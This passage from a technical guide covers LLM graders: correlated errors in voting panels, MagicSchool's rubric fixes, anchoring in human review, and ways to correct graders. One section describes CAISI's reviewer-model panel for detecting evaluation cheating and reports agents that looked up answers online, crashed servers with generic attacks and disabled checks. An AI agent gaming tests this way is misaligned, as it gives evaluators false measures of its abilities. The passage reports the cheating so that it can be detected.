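Repeated runs of one model often share most of their errors. Suppose that 396 of the 495 wrong flags in the transcript example have the same cause: the agent ran its tests through a script with an unusual name, and the grader never counts this as testing. Suppose also that the grader always misses 8 of the 100 faulty transcripts, and that its remaining errors are random. Requiring a unanimous fail over three runs then leaves all 396 of those wrong flags and catches 86 faults. Precision rises from 15% to only 18%, compared with 98% if all the errors were independent. The rule also loses fewer real faults than it would with independent errors,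 only four of the 90 that a single run would catch.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with the randomness setting at zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the pairs, so voting could not have changed those verdicts, right or wrong. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found more variation, with an average flip rate of 13.6%, and over 20% on more than a quarter of the questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting made graders more reliable at checking agents' work against single criteria, though each extra vote helped less.

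Panels of different models share fewer errors than repeated runs do, but still a great many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Here φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. Nine models from seven developers had a φ of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same φ would raise that number toward a limit of 1/φ, or about 2.6.

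The nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Models with the same error rates but independent errors would be expected to reach about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. The expected rate with independent errors is about 0.02%, so unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

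Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are readings that a large minority of people shared. This doesn't explain the whole result, because on a benchmark of answer pairs with fixed correct answers, the nine models were worth only 2.0 independent votes, and the best single model beat the panel by 95.5% to 92.7%. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or using an established statistical method for combining unreliable labels, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting on any of the four datasets. A team that wants to use the best single model instead of a panel needs labelled data to identify it.

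Even graders with very different designs can make the same errors. The earlier comparison of the grader Decider with LLM judges, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also tested Jev, which returns probabilities without writing text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Pooling the judges' verdicts never significantly improved on the most accurate judge.

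A panel's make-up also affects which way it errs. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of seven models checked code. It rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was clear, but 33.7% when it was close. Most members were strict, so close votes tended to end in rejection. A close vote is also a reason to send the item to a person for review.

A panel can also agree on a verdict that is more definite than the evidence supports. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had a panel of three models fact-check claims against relevant evidence and allowed "conflicting" as an answer. Of the 150 claims labelled conflicting in the dataset, the panel's majority called 28 supported or refuted. One of these was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but made an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered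 "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so averaging confidence would not have helped.

A team could use a minority veto, in which a single "conflicting" vote blocks a firm label. This would also leave open some claims on which the evidence is clear. Xu could not finish an independent check of the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the share of 28 in 150 depends on the original annotators having been right.

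### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots. It runs LLM graders over test cases and samples of real traffic to find faults that call for a change to its products. Each grader checks for one fault, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and returns a pass or fail with a reason. Analysts then read the failures. A separate system handles live moderation, so these graders don't block anything a student sees.

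Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how false alarms came to dominate the analysts' queue. Over six months, the graders reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. As mentioned earlier, a second model did not confirm 94% of these failures. Most were probably false alarms, because when the team later checked 4,002 flags on test cases, it judged 99.4% of them false. In another incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate to establish that the measurement had changed, not the product.

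The team made three kinds of change to 21 graders. One was to run most of them up to five times on each item, with the same model and rubric, and report a failure only if every run failed the item. The runs happen one after another and stop at the first pass, which reduces the number of runs. In the transcript example, the grader would average about 1.07 runs per transcript instead of 3, because it passes most transcripts on the first run. However, one mistaken pass can clear a faulty item that later runs would have failed. If an early run fails an item and a later one passes it, the system records the split at a lower priority.

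The team also chose the model separately for each grader. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most judgments of tone, writing and teaching quality, GPT-5.4 mainly for structural and mathematical checks, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for one grader.

Finally, the team changed the rubrics to reserve "fail" for clear and substantial faults. Depending on the grader, they required the fault to be unambiguous, required it to dominate the response, or stopped any single checklist item from causing a failure. Long checklists produce false alarms because each item gives the grader another chance to find a fault mistakenly. If any one of ten items can fail a response, and each independently misfires on 1% of good responses, nearly 10% of good responses will fail.

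The sycophancy rubric shows how these edits work together. In the old version, any one of four triggers failed a response: a hollow opening, empty praise for a question or false confirmation of an answer, a change of opinion under pressure, or excessive praise. Only three phrases of praise in a short span counted as excessive, so the grader failed warm feedback that also corrected the student if it had three phrases like "Your paragraph correctly identifies both causes; let's sharpen the second" close together.

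The new version requires four conditions to hold at once:

1. The grader can quote the offending text.
2. The fault is unambiguous on a careful first reading.
3. Sycophancy is the main substance of the response.
4. The response fits one of the four old triggers.

The excessive-praise trigger now requires at least five phrases of praise, and the praise must visibly displace the teaching. If a grader has to go through the response sentence by sentence to reach five, it must pass the response. For example, the old rubric would fail a reply with three compliments and a specific correction because of the count. Under the new rubric, the reply passes because the compliments aren't its main substance, even though the grader can quote them.

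The team measured the combined effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases, designed to be difficult, and on 570 synthetic cases with severe faults.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags on the 2,482 test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real faults among those flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Share of test cases flagged, median grader | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Share of severe cases caught, lowest grader | 73.3% | 100% |

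Much of this improvement came from repairing two very poor graders. One flagged 54.71% of the test cases for shallow answers, and the other flagged 43.71% for signs of AI-style writing. Together they produced about 61% of the original flags. The sycophancy grader went from about eight flags to none.

The number of real faults found rose from 24 to 43. Stricter voting can't explain the increase, because with the same model and rubric, requiring more failed runs can only remove flags. The extra faults could have come from the new models or from wording the team added to nine rubrics to catch priority faults. They could also reflect a change in how the team checked the flags. The team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original flags and had people assess the rest, but people read all 88 of the later flags. This difference doesn't change the main result, because the original precision would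 have been only about 3% even if the fixed rules had wrongly dismissed 100 real faults.

Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from voting. In an early trial on three graders, they kept the rubric fixed and went from one run to three under unanimous fail, which flags an item only if every run fails it. Flags fell by about 40% on average. If the runs had erred independently, nearly all the false flags would have disappeared, so this is further evidence that repeated runs share their errors. Five of the final graders run only once, so their improvement comes entirely from the rubric and the model. Based on their development logs, the team thinks the rubric edits contributed most to the gain in precision.

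The graders may also do worse on new material than these results suggest, because the team tuned and tested them on the same 2,482 cases. Five other graders, which checked whether responses followed instructions, still flagged 2% to 21% of the cases after tuning, and the team did not include them in the group of 21 graders. Softer rubrics also change what counts as a fault, so some of the old flags may have been right under the old wording.

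The perfect score on severe cases is weak evidence of how well the graders catch ordinary faults. The team designed every severe case to be unmistakable and dropped any that people found borderline or on which people and LLM judges disagreed. Some graders also had few severe cases. The smallest set had 12, so a perfect score is consistent with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. For the student-safety grader, which had 79, the rate could be as low as 95.4%. Nobody measured how many moderate faults the new settings miss, and requiring a unanimous fail makes such misses more likely.

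### Graders that accept too much

Jain and colleagues tested 14 models as graders of programming feedback, and most accepted nearly everything. The same models had written the feedback, and people had labelled the feedback from six of them. The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the worst single grader's estimate was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of those six models.

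Taking a majority vote of all 14 graders reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points. Many outputs had no usable label, and after the researchers repaired most of these, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. The majority still recognised only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. MagicSchool's unanimous-fail rule would have caught only 2% of it, the share that all 14 graders recognised.

Jain and colleagues instead used a minority veto, in which four of 14 votes were enough to mark feedback as invalid. The largest error fell to 2.8 points. The rule correctly labelled 30.9% of the invalid feedback and 95.5% of the valid feedback. Missing labels had little effect on it, because a missing label doesn't count as a veto.

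The veto gives a good estimate of how much feedback is invalid, but it is poor at identifying which pieces are invalid. About 75 of every 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid. At the rates above, the veto would catch 23 of them, miss 52 and wrongly reject 42 valid ones. It would reject 65 in total, which is close to the true 75 because the misses and wrong rejections nearly cancel. But almost two thirds of the rejections would be wrong, so a teacher who removed the rejected feedback would mostly remove valid feedback.

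Lowering the threshold further would not solve this. All 14 graders missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so a one-vote veto could catch at most 74%. It could also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback, because only 58% had every grader's approval.

The researchers then stopped combining votes and estimated each grader's error rates directly. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a grader recognises a share s of valid feedback and a share t of invalid feedback, then

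share labelled valid = g × s + (1 − g) × (1 − t).

For example, suppose a grader labels 96% of valid feedback as valid (s) and 25% of invalid feedback as invalid (t). If 90% of a model's feedback is valid, the grader would label 93.9% as valid. Someone who knows s and t can work backwards from 93.9% to 90%.

Fourteen models wrote feedback and the same 14 graded it, which gave the researchers 196 observed shares. They used these to estimate 42 unknowns, one g for each writer and an s and a t for each grader. They used regression to find the values that best reproduced the observed shares, with a penalty for departing from values known from human labels. Without any human labels, the estimates largely followed the graders' lenient verdicts, and the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one writer's feedback, the method did about as well as the best voting rule. With labels for five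 writers, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

Comparing 1.2 with the veto's 2.8 makes the regression look somewhat better than it is, because 1.2 is an average over six tests and 2.8 is the worst result among six writers. Both methods also needed human labels, since the researchers used such labels to choose the four-vote threshold. The regression assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every writer. It corrects the estimated share of valid feedback but leaves individual labels unchanged.

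### Averaging confidence to find cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used averaged confidence to search its test records for cheating by AI agents. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works. For example, some agents looked up answers to cybersecurity challenges on the internet. Others crashed a server with a generic attack when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability.

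CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a panel of three reviewer models. Each receives the full transcript, the agent's original score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric that lists known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. The reviewer reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the confidences and reports cases that reach at least 5. If a reviewer that finds nothing counts as zero, no single reviewer could cause a report alone, and confidences of 9, 7 and 0 would lead to a report while 10, 4 and 0 would not.

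According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, averaging reduced the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistakes and gave a more graded measure of confidence. The extra information about each task also mattered, because the reviewers had struggled to tell from the transcript whether an agent had succeeded and often mistook legitimate solutions to hacking challenges for unintended ones. Adding more reviewers with the same prompt would probably not have fixed this, because they would have lacked the same facts.

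CAISI deliberately made its first reviewers "overzealous", for instance by telling them to flag any internet search. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the rubric. Disagreements among the reviewers helped people find unclear rules.

The search found that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of transcripts from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% for disabling checks. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities, the figure was 4.8%.

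At a cheating rate of 0.3%, a panel that wrongly flagged only 1% of clean transcripts would raise about three false alarms for every real case. CAISI's description of the system gives no error rates for the panel, so readers can't tell how many real cases fell below the threshold. CAISI expects evaluators to keep combining these tools with manual inspection, for example by using them to decide which transcripts people should read first.

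## Asking people to review a verdict

A person who checks a grader's verdict may know things the grader doesn't, but people, like models, are prone to anchoring, a drift towards a label they have already seen. Its strength depends partly on what the reviewer sees and when. Take the earlier example of a grader that flagged an agent's transcript because the agent said that all tests had passed but never ran them. A team can show this item to a reviewer in four ways:

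- Approve or reject: the reviewer sees the flag and its reason, then accepts or overturns it.
- Forced choice: the reviewer sees the same flag and reason, but has to pick a label from the rubric, with nothing selected in advance.
- Own label first: the reviewer reads the transcript and saves a label, and only then sees the grader's.
- Conflicting verdicts: the reviewer sees a flag from one grader and a pass from another, without knowing which grader gave which, and decides the case.

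### Time and independence

Approving a verdict takes one click, which can bias reviewers toward approval. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't have to. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. A review tool that asks for a written reason only when someone overturns a verdict creates the same imbalance. A forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing removes the imbalance because both take the same work, but the reviewer has still seen the grader's label.

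Reviewers are better protected against a wrong verdict if they label the item before seeing it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI system. In their first experiment, 150 people judged three cases each, and the advice was wrong only in the last. About half saw the advice before giving their own judgment, and the others saw it afterwards. Across two such experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging.

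Agudo and colleagues also describe earlier work with similar results. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's, and then predicted again, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's prediction first or never saw it. So it can help to show reviewers the grader's verdict after they have committed to a label. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who judged first were less likely to follow an AI's mistakes, but sometimes still did.

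Labelling without seeing the model's answers takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two people correct a model's emotion labels on 40 short texts, then label texts blind. Blind labelling took about 50% longer and agreement fell slightly, so they went back to visible labels for another 160 texts. That saved work, but anchoring could also explain the slightly higher agreement with visible labels. If correcting visible labels takes two minutes per item, 300 items take 10 hours, and labelling them blind would take about 15.

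Showing reviewers the LLM's label can save only a modest amount of time. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), visible labels cut the average time to annotate a video from 190 to 146 seconds. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found only a small saving when people marked up the meaning of sentences. Visible labels probably help most when producing the annotation takes longer than reading the item. Reviewers giving a yes-or-no label to a long transcript spend nearly all their time reading, so seeing the LLM's label probably saves them little.

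| Display | Reviewer time | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Lowest, especially when the reviewer agrees | Low, because agreeing is also the easiest answer |
| Forced choice | Slightly higher | Low to moderate, because the verdict is still visible |
| Own label first | Highest | High for the first label, lower for any later change |
| Conflicting verdicts | Low overall, if people see only the disagreements | Moderate, because the right answer may be neither of the two |

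These ratings combine results from different tasks. Those for the forced choice and the conflicting verdicts rest mostly on reasoning, not on direct comparisons.

### What 410 annotators did with suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested visible suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. They used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, and 200 from Boston about local problems. Annotators picked every theme that applied from a fixed list of 20 themes for New York and 41 for Boston. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

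For the New York excerpts, a control group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw labels from GPT-4. The first saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second in the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third already highlighted in the answer form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers repeated the control and the GPT-4 list headed "Suggested tags" on the Boston excerpts.

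People who saw suggestions took longer on average than people who did not. In New York, the control group took 54.3 seconds per excerpt, while the groups with suggestions took between 66.2 and 91.1 seconds. In Boston, people took 72.2 seconds without suggestions and 84.4 with them. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that suggestions do not save much time, but weak evidence that they slow people down.

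People with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. Their results on simple comprehension questions did not change significantly. Their labels, however, moved a long way towards the model's:

| New York excerpts | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 labels chosen by at least 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels chosen by at least 4 of 5 people | 24% | 56–65% |
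| GPT-4 labels chosen by all 5 people | 8% | 28–38% |

Full agreement was highest, at 38%, when the suggestions were already highlighted. The five people agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestion, so a team that saw only this figure might overestimate how reliable the labels were.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to test the models. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the control group's labels, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On a theme about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The control group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

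The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided annotators had only low or medium agreement with each other, and some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked. The annotators were also crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, so experts might resist suggestions better. But neither point makes an audit reliable when reviewers can see the verdicts. If a grader gets 100 of 500 verdicts wrong and reviewers who see those verdicts overturn only 40 of them, the audit will report 92% accuracy instead of 80%, and the reviewers will have approved 60 wrong labels.

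### Designs meant to reduce anchoring

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo, the language-learning company, built a dataset of short texts in 11 languages. Annotators decided what each text revealed about its speaker, such as whether the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. The team used model predictions to choose which texts to label again, taking about twice as many where a model disagreed with the old label as where it agreed. One trained annotator per language then relabelled these texts before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert checked a random sample and some of the remaining disagreements, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

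This rule stops a plausible model answer from replacing a human one in a borderline case, but it also preserves some of the annotator's mistakes. Gao and colleagues did not measure how much anchoring the design avoided. GPT-4o also had some influence before labelling began, because it helped find patterns for the new guidelines, which experts then reviewed and rewrote.

Microsoft's software for refining a grader's rubric has two views. According to Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow*, the standard view hides the AI's grade and rationale while the reviewer enters a grade from 1 to 5 and a written reason. The full view shows both grades for comparison. Requiring a reason for every grade also means that disagreeing takes no more writing than agreeing. However, a reviewer can switch views at any time, so the tool doesn't enforce the blinding. Microsoft calculates agreement as

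alignment = 100% × (1 − |AI grade − human grade| / 4).

A grader that is one point too generous on every response scores 75%, which Microsoft's guide counts as "good". A team should check the direction of the differences as well as their average.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of a small language model, used stricter blinding. An outside annotator worked from a file that contained neither the experimental condition nor the automatic first label, so the annotator could not reveal either one. The paper also reports that its two human annotators agreed 84% of the time on the main yes-or-no distinction, with a kappa of 0.68, before they reconciled their labels. Agreement measured after a discussion would provide little evidence of how clear the rubric was.

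*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool from Singapore's government technology agency. Reviewers see the grader's label and the evidence highlighted in the text, and they must choose a label from the rubric instead of approving or rejecting the grader's. Eight people tried the tool for three weeks and reviewed about 40 outputs. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire said it made their evaluations more efficient, but the trial had no comparison group and did not measure anchoring, the pull of the grader's label on the reviewer's choice.

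Anchoring would matter a lot in Kaleidoscope because the tool uses reviewers' labels to decide which graders may score the rest of the material. If reviewers lean towards the first grader's labels, that grader and others like it will pass the test more easily.

In *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), two models transcribed each field, such as a doctor's name or address, from French medical directories published between 1887 and 1906. If the models agreed, the system accepted the text. If they disagreed, a person saw the scanned page and both versions, with the differing characters highlighted, and entered the correct text. A second pair of models and another reviewer did the same job separately, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results.

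On one page with 380 fields, the four models had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%. The first two reviews produced versions with error rates of 3.0% and 0.8%, and the rate after the final review was 0.3%. Reviewers corrected 70 and 100 fields in the first two reviews and 16 in the final one. The final reviewer had also done one of the earlier reviews, so the last check was not fully independent.

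One of the two remaining errors shows how conflicting verdicts can still mislead a reviewer. A hyphen split the surname "Taibout" across two lines. One model read "Taitbout" and another "Taihout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout". The other pair of models had agreed on the same wrong spelling, so the final reviewer never saw the name. Two people had earlier transcribed the page without help from a model, and their reconciled version had the right name, although Yi thinks any reader would be likely to misread such unclear print. One case proves little, but it is a good reason to offer "neither" as an answer.

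The screen also called the two versions "Reference" and "Hypothesis". Since "reference" usually means the correct answer, neutral names such as A and B, in random order, would be safer. Yi argues that showing two versions reduces anchoring, but did not test this. A check of 60 fields on which the models had agreed found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### Dietz's case against correcting the judge

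Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues against having people verify and correct a grader's verdicts at all. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that people who see the machine's answer first anchor on it, and that under time pressure they approve it without much thought. If the team then uses their corrections to adjust the grader, the grader learns from labels that its own errors have influenced. The University of New Hampshire essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls the result "expensive theater".

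Dietz regards blind labelling as safer but still unsatisfactory. People who have to give a long answer a single score get no help with a difficult task, may overlook details, and tend to change their standards as they go. Dietz proposes that people instead write down what a good answer must contain or avoid, in small pieces called "nuggets", and that a language model only check which answers contain them.

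In one example, an expert reading answers about the avocado trade highlights a passage on criminal groups in Mexico and adds a short note. The model turns the note into a question it can ask about every answer. Before accepting the question, the expert sees which answers match it and can reword it if it is too broad or too narrow. For the flagged transcript, the nuggets might be "Does the agent say that the tests passed?" and "Is there a tool call that ran them?"

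The argument against correction is strong where labels are a matter of interpretation, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, but weaker where reviewers can check a verdict against a source. Yi's reviewers saw model output and still removed most of the errors, because they had the scanned page in front of them. The argument also doesn't apply to the first labels in Duolingo's procedure or in Microsoft's standard view, since people choose those before they see the model's labels.

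Some evidence supports the objection to blind labelling. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight people judged whether published papers had realised a model's predictions, without seeing the automated judge's answers. On the 30 items with at least two raters, the raters' agreement with each other was barely better than chance (kappa 0.135). But they had only brief instructions, while the automated judge had a rubric with defined levels and examples. Giving people the same rubric would be an obvious first remedy, and much simpler than replacing the labelling task.

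Nuggets don't remove the problem entirely either. The expert reads model-written answers for ideas and can adjust the weights after seeing how the systems rank, which makes it easy to favour an expected winner. Dietz recommends randomising the order of the answers and hiding the system names to limit the bias from reading them. An LLM grader still does the matching, so someone has to audit it. The method also suits facts better than qualities such as rudeness, which are hard to divide into separate pieces. Dietz presents a prototype but no controlled test of whether it produces better labels.

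### When reviewers know a machine gave the grade

Reviewers can react to the supposed source of a label as well as to the label itself. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or to an AI system. The grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades.

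| Version | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. The paper reports that this left their grades 22% further from the fair grade, a figure based on the adjusted difference. The raw averages differ by about 14%. For lenient grades the difference was not significant, but the interval is wide enough to allow a sizeable effect in either direction. A teacher who left the harsh grade of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair grade, so the averages also show that many grades stayed well short of a full correction, whether or not teachers thought an AI had given the original grade.

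The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, but not among the others, although the differences between these groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, and they gave these ratings only after grading. The task was unusually easy, since the fair grade followed directly from the marked answers.

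Other reviewers give a machine too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists underweighted an AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. The researchers concluded that a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people found suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

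A team therefore can't predict from these studies whether its reviewers will trust a machine's label too much or too little. It can avoid the problem by not telling reviewers where the label came from. If reviewers must know they are checking an AI, a warning may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors, but a team would do better to test reviewers on known errors than to select them by their opinions of AI.

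### A review protocol

In the following procedure, the reviewer assigns a label first, then uses the grader's verdict as a second opinion. This procedure suits audits and decisions with serious consequences.

1. **Choose the reviewers.** As in an audit, one trained person is enough for objective facts. Two people should separately label anything that depends on interpretation, and a third with more expertise should settle disputes. None of them should have a stake in the grader's score. Before they start, each labels about 20 items with known answers, using the same rubric and examples as the grader.

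2. **Prepare the items.** Reviewers get the whole item and any facts needed to judge it, such as the task description and the tool logs. The file leaves out the grader's label, reason and confidence. It also mixes flagged and passed items in random order. If the queue contained only flagged transcripts, hiding the flags would achieve nothing, because reviewers would soon realise that every item had one.

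3. **Record a first label.** The reviewer chooses from all the labels in the rubric, including one for items that the rubric or evidence leaves open, and points to the passage that supports the choice. Every label requires the same amount of writing. The software then locks the answer.

4. **Show the other verdict.** If the labels differ, the reviewer sees the grader's label and reason under a neutral name. This is useful because the grader may have noticed a test run in message 212 that the reviewer missed. The reviewer can keep the first label or add a second one, with the evidence that prompted the change, but can't overwrite the first.

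5. **Settle what remains.** The third person sees the competing labels and reasons as A and B, in random order, and may choose neither. If both labels are reasonable under the rubric, the item stays open and goes to whoever maintains the rubric.

6. **Keep the history.** The record includes every label in order, the supporting passages, the time taken, the reason the item was selected, and the versions of the rubric and grader. The team measures the grader's accuracy and the reviewers' agreement from the first labels, and acts on the final ones. The recorded reasons can later help to improve the grader.

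A team with too many items for the full procedure can use it on a random sample and use a forced choice with a visible verdict on the rest. The team can then test for anchoring by comparing the two groups. Suppose reviewers disagree with 40 of 200 verdicts (20%) when they label first, but overturn only 16 of another 200 random verdicts (8%) when they can see them. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the 40 disagreements may be the reviewers' own mistakes, so the third person should settle them before the team concludes that 12% of the visible verdicts were errors that reviewers missed.

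## Using human corrections to change the grader

When a reviewer overturns a wrong flag, one label becomes right, but the grader will make the same mistake on the next similar item unless somebody changes it. Suppose the grader flagged an agent's transcript for claiming that tests had passed when it never ran them, and a reviewer found that the agent had run them through a script with an unusual name. The stored correction holds the transcript, the grader's verdict, the reviewer's label and the reviewer's reason. A team can use it to change the grader in four ways:

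- Adding an example: the prompt shows the relevant part of the transcript with the right label and the reason.
- Editing the rubric by hand: someone adds a rule, such as "any command that runs the project's tests counts, whatever its name".
- Having a model rewrite the rubric: a language model reads this error and others and proposes new wording, which the team tests on labelled items.
- Retraining: the team adds this item and many like it to the data used to train the grader.

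| Route | Corrections needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Example in the prompt | A few, covering every label | The grader copies a surface feature of the example |
| Hand edit | One to reveal a gap, many more to check the edit | The new rule breaks verdicts that were right |
| Rewriting by a model | About 160 to 900 | The new rubric fits the tuning items and little else |
| Retraining | About 800 to 20,000 | The grader becomes too strict or too lenient elsewhere |

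The numbers are rough guides from studies of different tasks, and none of them compared all four routes on the same corrections. Any route will carry mistakes in the corrections into the changed grader, including wrong labels that reviewers approved because they had seen the grader's verdict first.

### Examples and hand edits

Adding a correction to the grader's prompt as an example takes the least work. In LangSmith, LangChain's software for testing LLM applications, a person opens a grader's score, types in the right one and can attach an explanation. If the grader is set up to use examples, the software automatically inserts that explanation into the prompt. LangSmith's documentation gives no evidence of how much this helps.

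A few well-chosen human labels can clearly improve a grader. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Using 16 human labels per topic to write the programs raised their agreement score, α, by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, and which passages were labeled mattered more than how many. LLM judges given the same labels as examples also improved, but on one collection they still graded too high. The paper suggests the programs did better because their writer turns the labels into explicit rules.

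A grader given a corrected example has to infer the rule behind it. From the oddly named script, it might learn to accept scripts with that name, or to pass any transcript that looks similar. Someone can instead write the rule into the grader's instructions by hand, but they first have to find the cause of the error. The team sorts its corrections by cause, writes a rule for each cause that recurs, and reruns the grader on all its labelled items. MagicSchool edited its rubric by hand.

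The rerun has to include verdicts that were already right, because an edit to the grader, like a second review, can introduce more errors than it fixes. A team that stores only overturned verdicts can't check for this, so it should store confirmed ones too.

### Separate items for tuning and testing

The more versions of a rubric a team tries, the more important it is to test the grader on items the team did not use to write or choose the rubric. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on 100 labelled items, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck. Different versions of one rubric share many errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but the team can measure it only by testing on new items.

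A team that tries many versions of a grader needs three sets of items. It reads the errors in the tuning set to get ideas for changes, uses the validation set to choose between versions, and uses the test set once, to measure the chosen version. The test set should be a blind audit sample, because corrections from a queue of doubtful items contain too many hard cases. Related items, such as ten attempts at the same task, should go in the same set. If the team reads the test errors and edits the rubric again, it needs a new test set.

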